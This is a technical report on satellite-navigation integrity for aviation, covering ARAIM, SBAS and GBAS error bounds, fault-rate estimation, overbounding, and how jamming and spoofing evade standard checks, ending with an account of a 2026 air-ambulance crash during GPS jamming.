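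| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| P_sat | Probability that a given satellite has a narrow fault | 10⁻⁵ |
| P_const | Probability that a given constellation has a wide fault | 10⁻⁴ |
| σ_URA | Cautious standard deviation of the satellite's clock and orbit error, for integrity | 0.75 m |
| σ_URE | Realistic standard deviation of the same error, for accuracy and false alerts | 0.50 m |
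| b_nom | Largest constant bias that a healthy satellite may have | 0.50 m |

The receiver adds its own estimates of atmospheric error, noise and multipath to both standard deviations.

The receiver begins by listing the fault hypotheses. The example has ten satellites, five in each of two constellations, so there are ten possible narrow faults and two wide ones. Each of these twelve events can happen or not, which gives 4,096 combinations. The receiver starts with single events and moves on to multiple ones, calculating the prior probability pₖ of each hypothesis k, until the total probability of the remaining hypotheses is negligible. Here it stops after the twelve single events. The other 4,083 faulty combinations have a total probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which the receiver subtracts from its integrity budget as though each would cause a dangerous error.

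Next, it solves for the position once with all the satellites and once for each hypothesis:

x̂ₖ = (GᵀWₖG)⁻¹GᵀWₖy

Here x̂₀ is the full solution and x̂ₖ is the solution without the satellites assumed faulty under hypothesis k. Wₖ is a diagonal matrix of weights, which are zero for those satellites and one over the error variance for the rest. G now has a separate clock column for each constellation, since their clocks are not exactly aligned.

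For the vertical coordinate, the receiver then checks every hypothesis against a threshold Tₖ:

|x̂₀ − x̂ₖ| ≤ Tₖ, where Tₖ = Q⁻¹(P_FA / 2N) × σ_ss,k

Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u, and Q⁻¹ is its inverse. P_FA is the false alert budget for the vertical tests, N is the number of hypotheses, and σ_ss,k is the standard deviation of the separation when there is no fault. Dividing by N splits the budget equally among the tests, and the factor of 2 allows for errors in both directions. With a budget of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and twelve hypotheses, each threshold is 5.11 standard deviations.

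If all the tests pass, the vertical protection level (VPL) is the value that solves the integrity equation:

2Q((VPL − b₀) / σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ − bₖ) / σₖ) = R

The sum runs over the N hypotheses. σ₀ and σₖ are the standard deviations of the vertical error in the full solution and in solution k. b₀ and bₖ are the largest vertical errors that the satellites' constant biases could add to each. R is the part of the vertical integrity budget left for the monitored hypotheses. The first term is the chance that ordinary noise alone makes the error exceed the VPL. Each later term is the chance that fault k is present, multiplied by a bound on the chance that the error exceeds the VPL without an alert. VPL appears in every term, so the receiver solves the equation numerically, for instance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer.

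With a total fault probability of 10⁻⁴ shared equally among the five height readings, no biases and a budget of 10⁻⁷, the equation gives a bound of 2.67 metres, the same as the simple calculation. If faults are ten times more likely, the bound rises only to 2.98 metres, because the tail of a normal curve falls so steeply that a little extra distance makes up for the higher rate. Doubling the standard deviation of the readings would double the bound. So if the errors are normal, an accurate standard deviation matters more than an accurate fault rate.

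In the ten-satellite example, the VPL is 18.3 metres, well within the 35-metre limit for LPV-200. One of the constellation-wide faults contributes most. Ignoring that constellation leaves five satellites, and the vertical error of the position computed from them has a standard deviation of 2.46 metres. The VPL is the sum of a 7.3-metre threshold for this fault hypothesis, 2.9 metres of possible bias, and an 8.1-metre margin for noise.

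The technical subgroup adds two tests for LPV-200 because ARAIM could allow sizeable errors to persist below the alert limit. The first requires that no undetected fault with a probability of at least 10⁻⁵ shift the calculated height by more than 15 metres, excluding noise. The second requires the ordinary vertical error to have a standard deviation below 1.87 metres. The example passes both, with a maximum shift of 7.3 metres and a standard deviation of 1.37 metres.

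The subgroup also recommends keeping the old residual test as an optional sanity check. If it fails while every separation test passes, the cause is not among the listed hypotheses, and the receiver should treat its protection levels as invalid.

### Where the fault rates come from

Classical RAIM receivers have fixed assumptions about GPS built in. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* explains that with ARAIM, the ground can revise these assumptions by sending an integrity support message with the values in the table above or the data to derive them. The slides *Advanced RAIM* (Berz, 2026), by the leader of ICAO's group on ARAIM standards, describe one message generator for each constellation and a monthly update. The satellites broadcast the message along with their navigation data, so the aircraft needs no new radio link. Until those broadcasts begin, receivers would use default values based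 on constellation operators' commitments in Annex 10.

UNSW's *EU publishes new Galileo Open Service Signal in Space Interface Control Document* (2024) reports that version 2.1 of Galileo's public signal specification defines the format of the message. Slides from the European Space Agency (ESA) show that each Galileo satellite would transmit the message for the entire constellation.

A monthly message cannot warn of a clock that failed five minutes ago. It only describes how often such things happen, and the receiver has to find the individual fault. The numbers in the message therefore need evidence behind them, and Walter and colleagues set out how to obtain it. They count a fault whenever a satellite's range error, at the worst place on Earth, exceeds a stated multiple of σ_URA. From k faults in T hours of observation, they estimate the rate as

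rate = (k + ½) / T

The extra half keeps the estimate above zero when nobody has yet seen a fault. The formula assumes that faults are independent and occur at a constant rate.

GPS had five narrow faults in the 11 years before the 2019 study, and none after 2012. Over those 11 years, 30 satellites accumulated about 2.9 million satellite-hours, for which the committed rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would have allowed 29 faults. The formula gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about a fifth of the committed rate. Walter and colleagues prefer to use the worst three-year period, which gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but they still advise against using a rate below 10⁻⁵.

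The rate of wide faults is much harder to estimate, because each hour of operation adds only one hour of evidence about the constellation, compared with 30 satellite-hours for faults in single satellites. GPS had no wide faults in those 11 years. Walter and colleagues add one imaginary fault to the count, so that a single real one would not immediately invalidate the estimate, and find that the record supports a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. They recommend a more cautious 10⁻⁴ for vertical guidance. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁵ by the same method would take 17 years without a wide fault.

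GLONASS, the Russian system, shows how badly the method's assumptions can fail. It averaged about 37 narrow faults a year, but had only two in 2015, followed by 31, 16 and 7 in the next three years. Some satellites failed again soon after recovering. The system also had two wide faults in nine years, each lasting about ten hours. Walter and colleagues concluded that its past performance might not reliably predict its future, and they declined to validate the GLONASS draft commitment for narrow faults.

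Galileo has a shorter record than GPS. FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* (2023) covers GPS from January 2008 but Galileo only from January 2020. ESA has also reviewed Galileo's signals up to May 2022 and listed events with high ranging errors. The FAA's Galileo data to mid-2023 cover three and a half years. Walter and colleagues consider that the minimum prudent period for validating a wide fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour in a newer constellation, and only if no wide fault occurred. Even with no wide faults, those data could not support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

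So the figures depend partly on trust in the operators. Walter and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that in 2019 many countries had still not approved even classical RAIM. Still, the GPS evidence is good for rare events, because there is a public commitment, a precise definition of a fault, and millions of satellite-hours in which independent observers could check performance against the commitment.

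### When the errors are not normal

The integrity equation models ordinary errors with normal distributions, but real clock and orbit errors often have heavier tails, so large errors occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. The usual remedy is an overbound, a simple distribution with tails at least as heavy as the true ones. If the overbound must also be normal, it may have to be very wide to cover a few large errors, which makes the protection level unnecessarily large.

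In *Jackknife ARAIM*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried a different test and a bound that follows the heavy tails more closely. In the test, the receiver leaves out one measurement at a time, predicts it from the others and compares the prediction with the actual value. Statisticians call this leave-one-out method the jackknife.

With the five height readings, the four good instruments predict 0 metres and the faulty one reads 10. That difference is five times the 2-metre separation, but its standard deviation is also five times larger, so the fault measures 8.9 standard deviations in both tests. Yan and colleagues prove that the equivalence is general, and in their simulations with normal error models, the two methods gave the same protection levels. The jackknife needs one number per suspect satellite, while solution separation needs three, one for each direction, so the jackknife saves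 a lot of computing when the error distributions are complicated.

They simulated a day of satellite geometry at 288 places around the world, using three years of orbit and clock data to model the ordinary errors. The last two columns of the table below show the share of the Earth where the VPL was under 35 metres for at least the stated fraction of the time.

| Constellations | Error bound | VPL at most places, 99.5th percentile | Share of Earth, 95% of the time | Share of Earth, 99.5% of the time |
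|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Normal | Over 50 m | 15% | 0% |
| GPS | Heavy-tailed | Under 45 m | 89% | 8% |
| GPS and Galileo | Normal | Over 60 m | 0% | 0% |
| GPS and Galileo | Heavy-tailed | Under 40 m | 63% | 4% |

The better error bound helps, but adding Galileo surprisingly makes the results worse with the normal bound. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the heavy tails of Galileo's errors. They argue that earlier studies, which found worldwide LPV-200 coverage with the same two constellations, assumed Galileo errors that were too small. Berz's 2026 roadmap still lists worldwide LPV-200 as the expected result of combining GPS with a second constellation on two frequencies.

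Part of this disagreement may be about where ordinary errors end and faults begin. Classing the largest errors as faults narrows the curve for the rest and raises the fault rate. In the height example, a tenfold increase in the fault rate raised the bound by only 12%.

With GPS alone, a wide GPS fault would leave no satellites to compute a position from. The GPS-only results can therefore give a finite VPL only by ignoring such faults, which Walter and colleagues reject for vertical guidance. The relevant results are those for GPS and Galileo together, where availability is well below the 99% minimum in Annex 10 even with the better bound.

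Speed is another obstacle, because an LPV-200 receiver has only six seconds to raise an alert. With GPS alone, the jackknife method took a median of 1.67 seconds per position on a laptop, compared with 4.11 seconds for solution separation with the same heavy-tailed bound. With both constellations, the times rose to 60 and 63 seconds, because many more hypotheses involve several satellites and the shortcut no longer helps.

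### Whether ARAIM is in service

ARAIM is not in service as of December 2026. ICAO included technical specifications for it in Amendment 94 to Annex 10, but manufacturers also need a receiver standard. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) schedules the first standard that includes horizontal ARAIM for June 2027 and lists vertical ARAIM only for consideration in a later revision. Berz's slides from September 2026 gave target dates of about 2026 for the initial horizontal service and about 2030 for the vertical one, but the horizontal date now looks too early.

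The draft standard includes a test that manufacturers will have to pass. Like classical RAIM, the test multiplies the probability of a fault by the probability that the receiver misses it. Blanch and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours, so the test includes a fault in every simulated hour instead. With up to 12 GPS and 12 Galileo satellites and the default fault rates, the probability of a fault is about 1.2 in 1,000 per hour. The receiver may therefore miss no more than about one dangerous fault in 12,000.

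That takes about 380,000 trials. In each, the simulator chooses a fault according to its probability and makes it grow steadily, in a direction close to the worst for the receiver, until the position error would reach one and a half times the protection level. A receiver that just meets the requirement should fail about 32 trials, and one with twice the permitted risk should fail about 63. The pass mark is 45 failures, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1% for either receiver.

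The simulator draws ordinary errors from normal distributions with the spread the standard specifies. A receiver can therefore pass the test and still give protection levels that are too small if real errors have heavier tails.

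## How ground networks bound the error

RAIM can only compare satellites with one another. SBAS and GBAS use ground receivers at surveyed positions, so they can calculate how far away each satellite should be and measure the error directly. They send aircraft a correction for each satellite and a standard deviation for the remaining error, which the aircraft uses to calculate its protection level. The hard part is choosing a standard deviation that also covers errors too rare to measure.

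### From the reference station to the aircraft

The American SBAS is the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), in service since 2003. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter hosted by Stanford University, describes its 38 reference stations across North America, each with three separate receivers. Every second, the stations send their measurements to master stations, where a corrections processor estimates the satellites' orbit and clock errors. Its statistical filter has an excellent record, but it is so complex that nobody has analysed every way it could fail. The designers therefore treat it as untrusted, and a much simpler safety processor checks its output. (A learned error model could also sit behind such a check, as a later section explains.)

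The safety processor applies each correction to the stations' measurements and checks the remaining error. If the error exceeds a threshold at two of a station's three receivers, the processor declares the satellite unusable. Otherwise it broadcasts the smallest of 14 permitted error bounds that the measurements can support. Two other codes mean "not monitored" and "do not use", and an aircraft that receives either one must leave the satellite out of its corrected position.

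The ionosphere gets its own corrections and bounds, on a grid of points five degrees apart. The aircraft interpolates between them.

Each message has 250 bits and takes a second to send, so the receiver must assemble the full set of corrections from many messages. Satellite clock corrections can arrive every six seconds, but ionospheric ones come only every five minutes. On a vertically guided approach, the receiver may use data for up to two update periods, which is ten minutes for the ionosphere. The bound has to cover any change in that time, and the vertical ionospheric delay at mid-latitudes has changed by as much as 4 metres in a minute.

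Warnings have to travel faster. An ICAO rule quoted by ESA gives the SBAS 5.2 of the six seconds allowed for an alert, which leaves 0.8 seconds for the aircraft's receiver. In the worst case, the time goes roughly as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next measurement | up to 1 s |
| Network, to and from the master station | up to 0.05 s each way |
| Calculation at the master station | about 1.8 s left |
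| Waiting for the next message to start | up to 1 s |
| Sending the message | 1 s |
| Travel up to the geostationary satellite and down | about 0.25 s |
| Aircraft receiver | 0.8 s |

The ICAO rule is stricter than the general definition of integrity risk because it counts any error beyond the protection level, even one still within the alert limit.

### Where 5.33 comes from

The receiver adds up four variances for each satellite, one each for the corrected orbit and clock, the ionosphere, the lower atmosphere, and its own noise and multipath. The total is σᵢ². The vertical protection level is then

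VPL = 5.33 × σ_V, where σ_V = √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the height error that a one-metre error on satellite i would cause. It comes from the geometry matrix and the weights, as in the previous section.

For a normal distribution, the probability of an error more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero is 2Q(5.33) = 2 × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ = 9.8 × 10⁻⁸. Rippl, Perea and colleagues round this to 10⁻⁷ in *Global Integrity combining ARAIM and SBAS*. The designers started from a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach, half of what Annex 10 allows, and gave 98% of it to vertical errors and 2% to horizontal ones. The horizontal multiplier on an approach is therefore 6.0.

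*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) gives an example with eight satellites. The height error has a standard deviation of 6.25 metres, so the VPL is 33.3 metres, just inside the 35-metre limit for LPV-200. If the aircraft loses a satellite that is 10 degrees above the horizon, the standard deviation rises to 9.1 metres and the VPL to 48.6 metres.

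Losing that satellite also changes how much an error on each of the others affects the position. A 25-metre error on one of them would move the eight-satellite position by 4 metres vertically, but the seven-satellite position by 50 metres. A reference station that checked only its own position, using all eight, would measure a harmless 4-metre error. The master station has no information about which satellites each aircraft is using, so it has to bound the error of every satellite separately, and those bounds must still be valid after the aircraft combines them.

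### One airport, several bounds

A GBAS has a few reference receivers at a single airport and sends its data, including corrections, to aircraft by VHF radio. The aircraft is so close to the station that most errors are nearly the same for both, so the corrections cancel them. Pervan's *Ground‐Based Augmentation System* gives the resulting position accuracy as about 1 metre.

With so few receivers, a fault in one matters more. The aircraft therefore calculates one bound for the fault-free case, H0, and another for the case where a reference receiver is faulty, H1. Ahn, Won and colleagues simulated both bounds for Jeju airport in South Korea in *Analysis of GBAS Availability and Requirement with respected to Protection Level*.

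VPL_H0 = 5.847 × √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²)

VPL_H1 = |Σ sᵢBᵢⱼ| + k × √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ,H1²), for the worst receiver j

The value 5.847 is for a station with four receivers. It corresponds to a probability of about 5 in a billion, which is so low because the fault-free case gets only a small share of the integrity budget.

In the second formula, Bᵢⱼ is the average correction for satellite i from all the receivers minus the average without receiver j. If one of four receivers has a 2-metre error and the others are perfect, the average correction is wrong by 0.5 metres, and B for the faulty receiver is also 0.5 metres. The rest of the formula covers ordinary noise in the remaining receivers, with a smaller multiplier k because receiver faults are rare. Solution separation in ARAIM uses much the same reasoning.

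A third bound covers errors in a satellite's broadcast orbit, which cancel less well the farther the aircraft is from the station. The aircraft uses the largest of the three bounds.

### Distorted signals and steep ionospheric fronts

Some faults can escape a simple comparison between the ground and the aircraft. For these, engineers write a threat model that specifies the nature, size and likelihood of each fault, then calculate the worst error that could get past the monitors.

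One threat is signal distortion. A GPS code consists of rectangular pulses, and faulty electronics on a satellite could mistime their edges or make them ripple. ICAO's threat model includes timing faults of up to 120 nanoseconds, while the GPS specification permits 10. The resulting range error depends on the receiver's design. A network of identical reference receivers could therefore detect no error while an aircraft receiver of a different design measured the wrong range.

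WAAS receivers sample each pulse shape at nine points, and a monitor detects any satellite whose pulse shape differs from the others. A distortion common to all the satellites would only shift the receiver's clock error, so the monitor ignores it. According to *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, GPS signals have sometimes changed suddenly, but never enough to require an alert from this monitor. *Potential use of GBAS techniques to improve SBAS signal quality monitoring* (Schenk, Narayana and Su, 2014) examines whether methods from GBAS could improve this monitoring.

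The ionosphere is a bigger problem for GBAS, because a steep front can lie between the aircraft and the station. *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions* (2026) gives the worst range error on one satellite as

error = g × (x + 2τv)

The gradient g is how fast the delay changes with distance, x is the distance from the station to the aircraft, and v is the aircraft's speed. Receivers smooth their measurements over a time τ of about 100 seconds, so the smoothed measurements lag behind a changing delay. The factor of 2 appears because the ionosphere delays the code but advances the carrier wave that the receiver uses for smoothing.

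The threat model for Brazil includes gradients of up to 860 millimetres per kilometre, nearly 60 times the standard deviation that the study assumes for ordinary nights. For an aircraft 4 kilometres away, flying at 70 metres per second, the error is 0.86 × (4 + 14), or about 15.5 metres. If the front moves quickly relative to the line of sight, a monitor at the station can detect it and limit the error to 0.86 × 4, or about 3.4 metres, but the monitor can't detect a front that keeps pace with the line of sight.

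For Category I, ICAO makes the ground station responsible for protecting against ionospheric fronts, while aircraft on Category III approaches also carry ionospheric monitors. The Category I station simulates a worst-case front for every set of satellites the aircraft might be using, including sets with one or two missing. If the vertical error could exceed 28.8 metres at the 200-foot decision height, the station broadcasts larger standard deviations until the aircraft's protection level exceeds the alert limit. This deliberately makes the service unavailable for that set, even if no front is nearby.

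### Overbounding

The multipliers above assume normally distributed errors, but real errors have heavier tails, partly because their spread varies with conditions. Errors may be normally distributed on both calm and stormy days, but with a larger spread on stormy days. The combined distribution then has more large errors than a single normal distribution would.

Engineers cannot measure the tail of the error distribution directly because the events in it are too rare. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per approach would be expected only once in ten million approaches, which add up to 47 years at two and a half minutes each. More stations would help less than it seems, because the same storm would affect many of them. Engineers therefore use an overbound in place of the unknown distribution.

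Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, give the standard definition. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is x or less. A distribution O overbounds the true error X if

F_O(x) ≥ F_X(x) for x < 0, and F_O(x) ≤ F_X(x) for x ≥ 0

In other words, an error beyond any given size, in either direction, must be at least as likely under the overbound as in reality.

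The normal curve has to allow for errors of every size, because otherwise the bound can fail when errors are added. Suppose two independent errors are each either +5 or −5 metres, with equal probability. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a bound of 5.33 metres, which neither error ever exceeds. For their sum, the formula gives 5.33 × √2, or about 7.5 metres, but half the time the two errors have the same sign and the sum is 10 metres in either direction. The formula fails because each error is always larger than 4 metres, and the curve gives errors that large far too little probability.

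When errors are added, the sum of their overbounds also overbounds the sum of the errors, provided that the errors are independent and that the true distributions and their overbounds are all centred on zero, symmetric and single-peaked. The errors can be replaced by their overbounds one at a time. Each replacement moves some probability outwards, equally on both sides. The shift on the positive side makes the sum more likely to exceed a given positive limit, and the shift on the negative side makes it less likely. Because the sum of the other errors is most likely to be near zero, the increase is always at least as large as the decrease. Scaling an error and its overbound by sᵢ also preserves the overbound. So if every σᵢ is the standard deviation of a normal overbound, a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_V overbounds the height error.

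A numerical example from Walter, Enge and DeCleene shows how much inflation this can take. They drew 2,900 errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 more from one with a standard deviation of 2. For a mixture in those proportions, in metres, the results are:

| Choice of σ | Bound, 5.33σ | True chance of a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m, from the calm data | 5.33 m | 2.6 in 10,000 |
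| 1.05 m, the standard deviation of all the data | 5.59 m | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| 2.00 m, the overbound | 10.66 m | 3 in a billion |

The obvious choice of σ, 1.05 metres, gives a risk more than 1,000 times too high. The bound has to nearly double because of 3% of the data. A σ of about 1.75 metres would just meet the one-in-ten-million level for this one error, but the normal curve would fall below the true one farther out, so it would not be a full overbound.

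If engineers can tell in advance which measurements belong to the noisy 3%, they can use the large σ only for those. This is why SBAS has storm detectors, and why error models depend on a satellite's elevation.

### When the conditions fail

Real errors often break the conditions of the theorem. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* points out that multipath and atmospheric delays can have different tails on the two sides, and that rare conditions can add extra peaks. Researchers have developed several ways around this, which Trilles and colleagues compare:

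| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | One curve bounds the left side and another the right, each shifted by a bias. The true distribution can have any shape. | The biases add up in full across satellites, and real data may require large ones. |
| Excess mass | The bounding curves may have a total probability above 1, so each fits its own side more easily. | A larger multiplier |
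| Two-step | Symmetric, single-peaked curves bound the data, and normal curves then bound those. | Complex fitting, which outsiders cannot easily check |
| Wide-sense | The true errors need not be symmetric or single-peaked. | An extra inflation factor |
| Core-tail | The far tail stays unknown, and the calculation assumes the worst about it. | Needs a very small tail probability |

The core-tail method accounts for the missing data most explicitly, but it gives a finite protection level only if the unknown part of each error distribution has a very small probability. If ten errors go into a position and the integrity risk is 10⁻⁷, that probability must be below about 10⁻⁸. Engineers can rarely show this, so, as Trilles and colleagues acknowledge, they often assume that the overbound holds throughout the tails.

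The independence of the errors is also doubtful, because neighbouring signals cross the same atmosphere. According to Inside GNSS, practitioners can only assume or "assert" that the theoretical conditions hold. The theorem is sound, but deciding whether it applies to a particular system requires evidence and judgement.

### What supports the numbers

In 2000, after concerns about how to prove WAAS safe, the FAA convened a panel of experts from government, industry and Stanford University. Over two years, the panel changed several parts of the design that could not be shown to provide the required integrity. Writing about the panel's work, Walter, Enge and DeCleene acknowledge that nobody can know the true error distribution down to 10⁻⁷. They think a body of experts has to accept the model based on physical knowledge, data and simulation together.

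Engineers use a different mix of measurements and caution for each threat. For the lower atmosphere, they have weather observations from many climates and add a very cautious bound. For the ionosphere, they rely heavily on measurements from the worst storms and use wide margins because they do not fully understand the physics. They have never seen a satellite fault make the code and carrier of the main GPS signal drift apart, but WAAS monitors for it because the electronics could fail that way and it has happened on other signals.

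The lack of past occurrences is a poor reason to leave out a threat, because even a fault that happens once a century has a probability of about 1.1 in a million per hour, 11 times the limit for en-route flight.

The bound must hold during ionospheric storms, however rare they are. But nobody can predict exactly when a storm will begin at mid-latitudes, so the panel allowed a small prior probability for the short time between the storm's start and its detection.

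The main threats on the panel's list are faults and errors in the satellites, the atmosphere, the ground equipment and the aircraft's use of the system, and do not include deliberate interference.

### The price of caution

WAAS height errors are typically below 1.2 metres 95% of the time, while the VPL in the eight-satellite example was 33 metres. A factor of 2.7 in this difference comes from requiring a bound that the error exceeds only one time in ten million, rather than 5% of the time. Roughly another factor of three comes from inflation, since Walter, Enge and DeCleene report that the broadcast bounds are about three times the normal fault-free values.

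When the storm detectors trip, WAAS raises its ionospheric bounds too high for the most demanding vertical guidance. Over North America, this reduces availability by less than 0.5%. India's SBAS loses more availability because the geomagnetic equator crosses the country and the ionosphere there is harder to model.

Brazil has the same difficulty with GBAS. *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions* cites an earlier estimate of 58.3% availability in Rio de Janeiro, against the required 99%. Accounting for how rarely extreme gradients occur raised this to 89.6%, but aviation normally assumes that such a gradient is present rather than averaging over its probability. Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, recommend dropping the worst-case approach for cars, trains and ships, which could then have smaller error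 bounds and better availability.

The 2026 study tried to narrow the worst case while keeping the worst-case approach. It simulated a second Brazilian airport on a day without significant ionospheric activity. With the standard threat model, the service was available 79.5% of the time, and all the losses came at night, when the model assumes the steepest gradients. A network of outside monitoring stations could rule out many of those gradients as they approached, which raised availability to 94.6% under cautious assumptions and 97.95% under optimistic ones, still short of 99%.

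A second frequency would help SBAS by removing most of the ionospheric delay. In simulations reported in *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, the American, European, Japanese and Indian systems provided LPV approaches over about 11% of the Earth's surface with one frequency. Two frequencies raised this to 31%, and correcting Galileo as well as GPS raised it to 59%.

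## Why jamming and spoofing escape the standard checks

RAIM works because satellites rarely fail together. GPS had nine range faults from 2008 to 2025 and never two at once, according to Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact of Spoofing*. In those 18 years, no more than one satellite at a time had an error above 5.64 metres. But someone with a transmitter can falsify every signal at the same time.

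Jamming is less of a threat to integrity than spoofing. A jammed receiver usually loses the satellite signals and stops giving a position, so the crew loses guidance but knows it. A spoofed receiver may keep giving a position that is wrong by kilometres.

### False signals that agree with one another

To move the computed position 2 kilometres north in the earlier five-satellite example, an attacker's false signals must shorten the northern pseudorange by 1,732 metres, lengthen the southern one by the same amount, and leave the other three unchanged. All five then fit the false position as well as they fitted the true one, so the residuals don't change. In general, for any d, adding Gd to the pseudoranges shifts the least-squares solution for position and clock by d and leaves the residuals unchanged.

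The horizontal protection level stays at 58 metres because the receiver calculates it from the satellite geometry and the expected noise. Solution separation doesn't help either, since every subset of satellites gives the same false position. Comparing GPS with a second constellation would expose an attacker who forged only GPS, but airliners can't yet do this because the major manufacturers use avionics that rely on GPS alone (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Turbulence*).

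SBAS can miss spoofing because its reference stations may be hundreds of kilometres from the aircraft. The stations receive the true signals and calculate good corrections, which the aircraft then applies to false pseudoranges. Even a nearby station may detect nothing, because an aircraft at cruising altitude can receive signals from a transmitter up to about 300 miles away that is below the horizon for ground receivers. Berz (2026), in *GNSS RFI Mitigation*, warns that interference measured on the ground differs from what aircraft experience.

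The people who wrote the rules knew about spoofing but thought it unlikely. In 2003, an ICAO conference adopted guidance that mentioned spoofers but offered no specific countermeasures, because spoofers seemed difficult to build, according to ICAO's *Updates on GNSS RFI matters and its future management* (2026). Cheap hardware and free software have since made spoofing much easier.

An attacker also has no fault rate that an engineer could put into the integrity equation. Satellite records support a rate of about one fault per 100,000 hours, but spoofing depends on where an aircraft flies and what somebody on the ground decides that day. Felux and colleagues describe how spoofing in the Black Sea changed after Ukrainian forces destroyed an oil platform in August 2024, which a Ukrainian spokesperson said had carried a spoofer. Around Kaliningrad, spoofing began only in late November of that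 year. For an aircraft crossing an area with an active spoofer, the probability of an attack is close to one, so the detector gets no help from the rarity of the event. (A later section explains what this means for proving that a detector is safe.)

### How often interference happens

Published counts of interference vary greatly, mainly because they measure different things. Airlines reported 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, according to IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025). About 70% of the reports were of jamming. IATA, the airlines' trade association, presented the figures at an ICAO meeting, which may be why they are sometimes attributed to ICAO.

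Automatic recorders give a much higher figure. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) presents Boeing data from 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s, collected between June 2024 and May 2025. Of 305,510 flights, 90,532 (30%) had symptoms of interference, nearly 400 times the rate in the airline reports. Part of the gap must come from the routes, since long-haul 777s often pass near conflict zones, but crews also don't report everything the recorders detect. The recorded rate was 77% in the airspace controlled from Ankara and 52% in Helsinki's.

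Most of the affected Boeing flights lost GPS. Another 19% had position errors (about one in 18 of all recorded flights), and 9% had date or time errors. The position category includes cases where the receiver only reported a large uncertainty, so it overstates how often crews had a false position.

To count spoofing alone, Felux and colleagues used the positions that aircraft broadcast to air traffic control through a system called ADS-B. They looked for sudden jumps and impossible speeds, and counted a false location only if several aircraft reported it. They found 1,000 to 1,500 spoofed flights a day from about May 2024, and fewer than 500 a day from around September. This method misses attacks on single aircraft and any that move the position smoothly.

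Later figures show that the problem persisted. Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights around the Baltic between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region. In June 2025, the FAA put the worldwide average at 900 spoofing reports a day, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*. Berz noted in September 2026 that a lot of interference occurs in places with no obvious link to a conflict.

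### Clocks, inertial systems and terrain warnings

A false position rarely sends an airliner far off course. Felux and colleagues found that most passenger aircraft recognise spoofing and stop using GPS to determine their position, although smaller aircraft with simpler equipment may not. Spoofing is still a problem because many other systems also use the satellite position or time.

The receiver calculates its clock error along with its position, so an attacker can falsify both. Murphy notes that many aircraft functions use GPS time without checking it against anything else. Text messages between pilots and controllers carry time stamps, so a wrong clock can cut off this link, and losing it matters most over oceans. Time errors are also the hardest to clear. In the Boeing data, 94% of flights that lost GPS recovered it before landing, but only 77% of flights with a wrong date or time recovered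 the correct one by then.

A receiver can seem to have recovered when it has not. In a briefing on interference, ICAO (2026) explains that false satellite data and times can stay in a receiver's memory and cause new position errors hours later. Its example is a flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024 that was spoofed early on and had major tracking problems afterwards. Only switching the receiver fully off and on again is certain to clear the memory.

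Inertial navigation uses no radio signals. It tracks the aircraft's movement by measuring accelerations and rotations and adding them up. Small sensor errors add up too, so the position drifts, and many aircraft use GPS to correct the drift. The combined position is excellent in normal conditions, but a false GPS position can corrupt it. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. One in ten still reported severely reduced navigation performance when it reached the ocean.

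The most dangerous effect may be on terrain warnings. The forward-looking part of the warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. If spoofing makes a cruising aircraft appear to be near a mountain, the system may issue a command to climb immediately, which is hazardous in busy airspace. Berz mentions a continuing discussion about whether pilots should switch off the forward-looking function only during spoofing.

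Jamming can do serious harm too. In May 2024, interference made the satellite approaches at Tartu in Estonia unusable. The airport had no suitable alternative, so it lost all its commercial flights for weeks until it introduced an approach based on ground beacons.

So far, authorities have responded mostly with procedures. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, revised its safety bulletin in July to add new training requirements and standard phrases for pilots and controllers. Some airlines show known interference areas on pilots' tablets so that crews can deselect GPS before entering them.

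### The King Air crash and the FAA's preparations

On 14 May 2026, a Beechcraft King Air air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS across the area at the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events but does not give a cause.

Shortly after midnight, the crew told the controller that the aircraft had lost GPS. They first asked for the satellite approach to Ruidoso, then for the conventional instrument landing system approach because GPS was gone. The military paused the jamming at air traffic control's request, and at about 00:07 the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal. A minute later the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. The night was clear but moonless, and the Capitan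 Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. At about 00:10, air traffic control told the military that it could resume jamming, and the aircraft crashed five minutes later.

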